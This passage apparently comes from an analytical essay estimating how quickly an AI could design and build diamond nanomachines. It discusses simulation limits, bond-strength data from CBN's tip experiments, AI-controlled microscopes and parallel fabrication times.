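| Stiffness of a solid bar | Well, if the bar is many atoms thick | Choose the best shape |
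| Stiffness of joints and mountings | Unknown, because nobody has designed them all | Design and simulate them |
| Friction | Within a factor of ten for some clean, simulated bearings | Reject surfaces likely to catch |
| Surface stability | Well for simple shapes, poorly for strained edges | Search for ways the surface could rearrange |
| Reaction outcomes | Well only when one outcome is strongly favoured | Choose reactions with a wide margin |

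An AI could save the most time on joints and mountings. Jones has long asked for a complete mechanism with flexible supports, specified atom by atom. Most of that is design work, and the basic physics is well understood. A capable AI could simulate many bases, braces and gear trains and discard those that shook too much, without running experiments.

Friction and surface stability are less predictable because they depend on details that a designer may not know, such as a missing hydrogen atom or an unexpected rearrangement of atoms at an edge. Reactions are even harder to predict, because small errors in the calculated energies can change the predicted product.

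Simulations of the germanium tool for placing carbon pairs on diamond have given different results depending on the method. In an early set of runs, the tool failed to deposit its carbon four times out of five. Peng and colleagues later used a more advanced simulation and found that it worked reliably. Nobody has tested the tool on diamond, so no experiment has settled the disagreement.

### Two bonds of nearly equal strength

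Experiment has settled one case, CBN's carbon-placing tool. The tool leaves its carbon on the surface only if the carbon's bond to germanium breaks before its new bond to silicon does.

On hydrogen-covered silicon the germanium bond usually breaks first, although Cowie and colleagues calculated that it was 0.061 eV stronger than the other bond. Blue and colleagues put the difference at 0.029 eV and warned that such a small difference makes the product hard to predict. Both differences are smaller than the common error in such calculations, which is about 0.1 eV.

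Bond energy is also an imperfect guide to which bond breaks under a pull. In a simple model of a stretched bond, the greatest force it can withstand is

F = √(D·k/8)

where D is the energy needed to break the bond and k is its stiffness. By this formula, the germanium bond would break first if it were only about 1.2% softer than the silicon bond, despite its slightly higher energy (own calculation). Bonds to germanium are generally softer than bonds to silicon, so this is a plausible explanation.

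Cowie and colleagues did get the right answer from a fuller calculation. They simulated the tool and the nearby surface together, and the germanium bond broke as the tool withdrew. This makes the case weaker evidence that only an experiment could have given the answer. But the simulation covered just one of several ways the tool's legs can attach, and the team published it alongside the experimental result. Without that result, an AI would have had two conflicting calculations and needed a good reason to trust one over the other.

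The behavior of the redesigned tool for removing silicon was much easier to predict. The carbon–carbon bond holding its head was about 0.3 eV stronger than the silicon–carbon bond, so Blue and colleagues expected the tool to keep its carbon and pull out silicon. It did so every time.

An AI could avoid many experiments by using only reactions with large energy differences. This would leave it fewer reactions to choose from, and a complete factory might need some with small energy differences.

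### How much machine learning helps

In an online debate about *Nanosystems*, one critic doubted that machine learning would help much, arguing that the proposed structures are too unlike the ones models are trained on. The critic also said that simulating the structures is intrinsically hard, and that simulations of atoms in motion were difficult to extend beyond picoseconds.

The point about duration is out of date. Researchers can now train a model on quantum calculations so that it predicts the forces between atoms with a small fraction of the computation. The 2026 simulations of diamond sliding over silicon nitride used this method and ran for 7 nanoseconds each, 700 times as long as a ten-picosecond run.

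Unfamiliar structures are a problem for such models, but an AI could reduce it. If a model's training data included no strained diamond edges, the AI could run quantum calculations on them and add the results. This would take computing time but no laboratory work.

Accuracy is harder to improve because a model trained on quantum calculations inherits their errors. If those calculations favor the wrong bond by 0.06 eV, the model will probably do the same, even though it runs faster. More accurate methods exist, but the computing time for the standard one rises roughly as the seventh power of the number of atoms, so doubling the number of atoms makes the calculation take about 128 times as long.

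Direct simulation also still can't capture rare events. Seven nanoseconds is less than a hundredth of the microsecond that Drexler's arm would take for one operation. To observe an error that happens once in 10⁸ operations, a researcher would need about 14 billion runs of that length (own calculation). An AI could instead search for unwanted reactions and calculate the barrier for each. It would probably find many that people have missed, though it could not be sure of finding them all.

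Few measurements exist that could correct the models. AlphaFold 2 learned from a large public archive of protein structures that experimenters built up over decades, whereas the main trials in CBN's three papers add up to 739 attempted reactions (own count), and the underlying data are private. The critic was therefore wrong to expect little from machine learning, but simulation alone will leave important questions open, as the critic said.

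### Two million operations

Drexler's arm contains about four million atoms, so even with a perfect design, a tool that placed two atoms at a time would need about two million operations to build it.

The best recent measurement of how long an AI-controlled operation takes comes from Oak Ridge National Laboratory. AZoNano's *Scientists Train AI to Build Custom Quantum Materials Atom by Atom* (2026) describes a scanning probe microscope that moves molecules across a copper surface under AI control. One program finds the molecules in the microscope's image. Another learned by trial and error which current, voltage and speed move a molecule to its target without damaging the microscope's tip.

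The system arranged 37 molecules in a honeycomb pattern in 25 hours, using about 900 attempts of roughly a minute each. That is about 24 attempts and 40 minutes per molecule in the finished pattern (own calculations). The pattern had the intended electronic signature, which is normally found in graphene. A person occasionally had to repair the tip.

This is good evidence that AI can take over much of an operator's work, but weaker evidence about building machine parts. The molecules slid across the metal, so the microscope could push a misplaced one again, whereas a carbon pair bonded in the wrong place is much harder to move.

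CBN's reactions probably take longer than a minute. In one hydrogen removal that Barrera and colleagues describe, the operator made four approaches and took seven images: some before the first approach, one after each approach, and a final one with a fresh molecule. If each image took five minutes, the reaction would take more than half an hour (own estimate).

| Time per operation | Example | Time for two million operations |
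|---|---|---|
| 1 microsecond | Drexler's arm, as calculated | 2 seconds |
| 1 second | A much faster microscope (assumed) | 23 days |
| 1 minute | One push by the Oak Ridge microscope | 4 years |
| 4.5 minutes | One atom swap by the Osaka group | 17 years |
| 40 minutes | One molecule in the finished Oak Ridge pattern | 150 years |
| 1 hour | A slow reaction with many images (assumed) | 230 years |

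*Own calculations for one tool working without a break. They leave out failed steps, hydrogen removal and repairs.*

Physics would allow a microscope much faster than today's. An STM forms its image by counting electrons, and at CBN's lowest current, 10 picoamperes, about 60 million electrons cross the gap each second. Measuring the current to within 10% takes at least 100 electrons per point, so an image of 256 by 256 points needs about a tenth of a second, and seven such images would take less than a second (own calculations). In practice, the microscope's moving parts and electronics make it slower, and an AI could help design better ones.

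The first machine might also be much smaller than Drexler's arm. *If Anyone Builds It* points to a later design, Drexler and Merkle's small braced platform, which has only 2,596 atoms. At two atoms per operation, building it would take 22 hours at one operation a minute, or 54 days at one an hour (own calculations). But the platform does not include the drive system, supply of tools or base that a working machine would need. Build time therefore depends as much on the size of the smallest useful machine as on the speed of the microscope.

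### Many tools at once

A thousand microscopes could each build a thousandth of the arm in 2,000 operations, which would take 33 hours at one operation a minute or 83 days at one an hour. A solid diamond piece with 4,000 atoms would be a little under 3 nm across (own calculations). Something would then have to detach each piece from its surface, turn it the right way round and bond it to the next, without letting it stick in the wrong place. Nobody has shown how to do this with diamond parts.

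Tools packed close together could also ruin each other. According to calculations on the germanium tools, two would fuse if their carbon ends met, and one could pull hydrogen off its neighbour and become useless. Tools therefore have to stay apart until they are needed. CBN already spaces its molecules out, and there would be plenty of room to do so. At one every 100 nm, two million single-use tools would fit in a square 0.14 mm wide (own calculation).

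Extra microscopes would be especially useful for testing. Confirming an error rate no higher than 1 in 10⁸ would take 300 million attempts. One microscope making an attempt every minute would need 570 years, but 10,000 microscopes could finish in three weeks (own calculations). The microscopes would first need matching probes, clean surfaces and a way to run without a person at each one.

Making large products requires many tools working in parallel. Chris Phoenix calculated in *Design of a Primitive Nanofactory* that a single machine placing a million atoms a second would need more than a billion years to make one gram. His factory would use a vast number of tiny fabricators, each producing a block 200 nm across. Robots would join eight blocks into one twice as wide, then repeat the process with the larger blocks until the product was about 10 cm across. One production cycle would take hours.

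A product of that size contains about 1.4 × 10¹⁷ of the smallest blocks, so the factory needs at least that many fabricators. If the number of fabricators doubled every hour, one could grow to that many in 57 hours (own calculations). Copying would therefore take days, even if building the first one took years.

Phoenix assumes that a working fabricator already exists, though he says that nobody had a complete design for one. He also declines to predict how long scaling up from one fabricator to a factory would take, because it would involve debugging and redesign. The fast part of the scenario begins only after someone has solved the problems of reactions, surfaces and contamination.

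### Minimum times and missing tools

The minimum times set by physics are short, from a fraction of a second to take an image to perhaps 20 minutes for a solar-powered machine to copy itself. However, friction would limit how fast a large factory could run without overheating. The estimates run to years because instruments are slow and no one knows what to build.

A simple formula separates the two kinds of delay:

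T = D/s + R·t

D is the time people would spend thinking, s is how many times faster the AI thinks, R is the number of experiments that must be done in sequence, and t is the time each takes. Running experiments in parallel helps only when they don't depend on each other's results.

The physicist who reviewed diamond mechanosynthesis guessed that factories of this kind were at least 60 years away at the pace of research at the time. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to think at least 10,000 times faster than people. If thinking took up nine-tenths of those 60 years, the AI would finish that part in about two days, but the six years of experiments would remain (own calculation). To go faster, it would have to run fewer experiments or shorten each one.

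New equipment can greatly shorten experiments. Before CBN developed its silicon chips, the team tried to make clean, flat probes inside the microscope. In one method, they pressed the probe into the surface, applied up to 40 volts and slowly pulled it away to draw out a bridge of silicon. Barrera and colleagues say that getting a good probe took from a few hours to a month. Heating a prepared chip for five minutes now reliably produces one.

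Other delays come from handling materials. CBN bakes each new silicon sample in a vacuum for several hours, heats it to 1,200 °C, and lets it cool for at least 20 minutes before adding molecules. An AI that thinks faster would still have to wait for each sample to cool, though a laboratory can prepare several at once.

Diamond has been much harder to work with than silicon. Moriarty's group spent ten months trying to image it and got only a few poor pictures. Diamond is so hard that touching it can ruin the tip, and the researchers then had to move the tip to a metal sample to restore it before returning to the diamond. On silicon, they could often repair a tip by pressing it gently into the surface. An AI trying to build in diamond would need to solve this problem early, or start with silicon.

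Contrary Research quotes Drexler as saying in 2022 that the field was still "building tools that will enable us to build tools". People disagree about how fast an AI could get through that sequence. The physicist expects that building an automated laboratory would itself take more than a few years. A defender of the scenario replies that superintelligent AIs directing willing people could do it in a year or two, or less. This defender guesses about a 50% chance of some very powerful nanofactory, but only about a 5% chance that it would be diamondoid, because a good-enough material would be easier to develop.

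The disagreement is largely about R. If designing a tool, making the molecule and testing it took two weeks, ten rounds would take 20 weeks and a thousand would take 38 years (own calculations). CBN's silicon-removing tool suggests that some problems need few rounds, because a change based on calculated bond strengths produced a tool that worked in every reported trial. The eleven unexplained failures in placing carbon are harder to plan for, because an AI would have to find their causes before designing a tool to avoid them.
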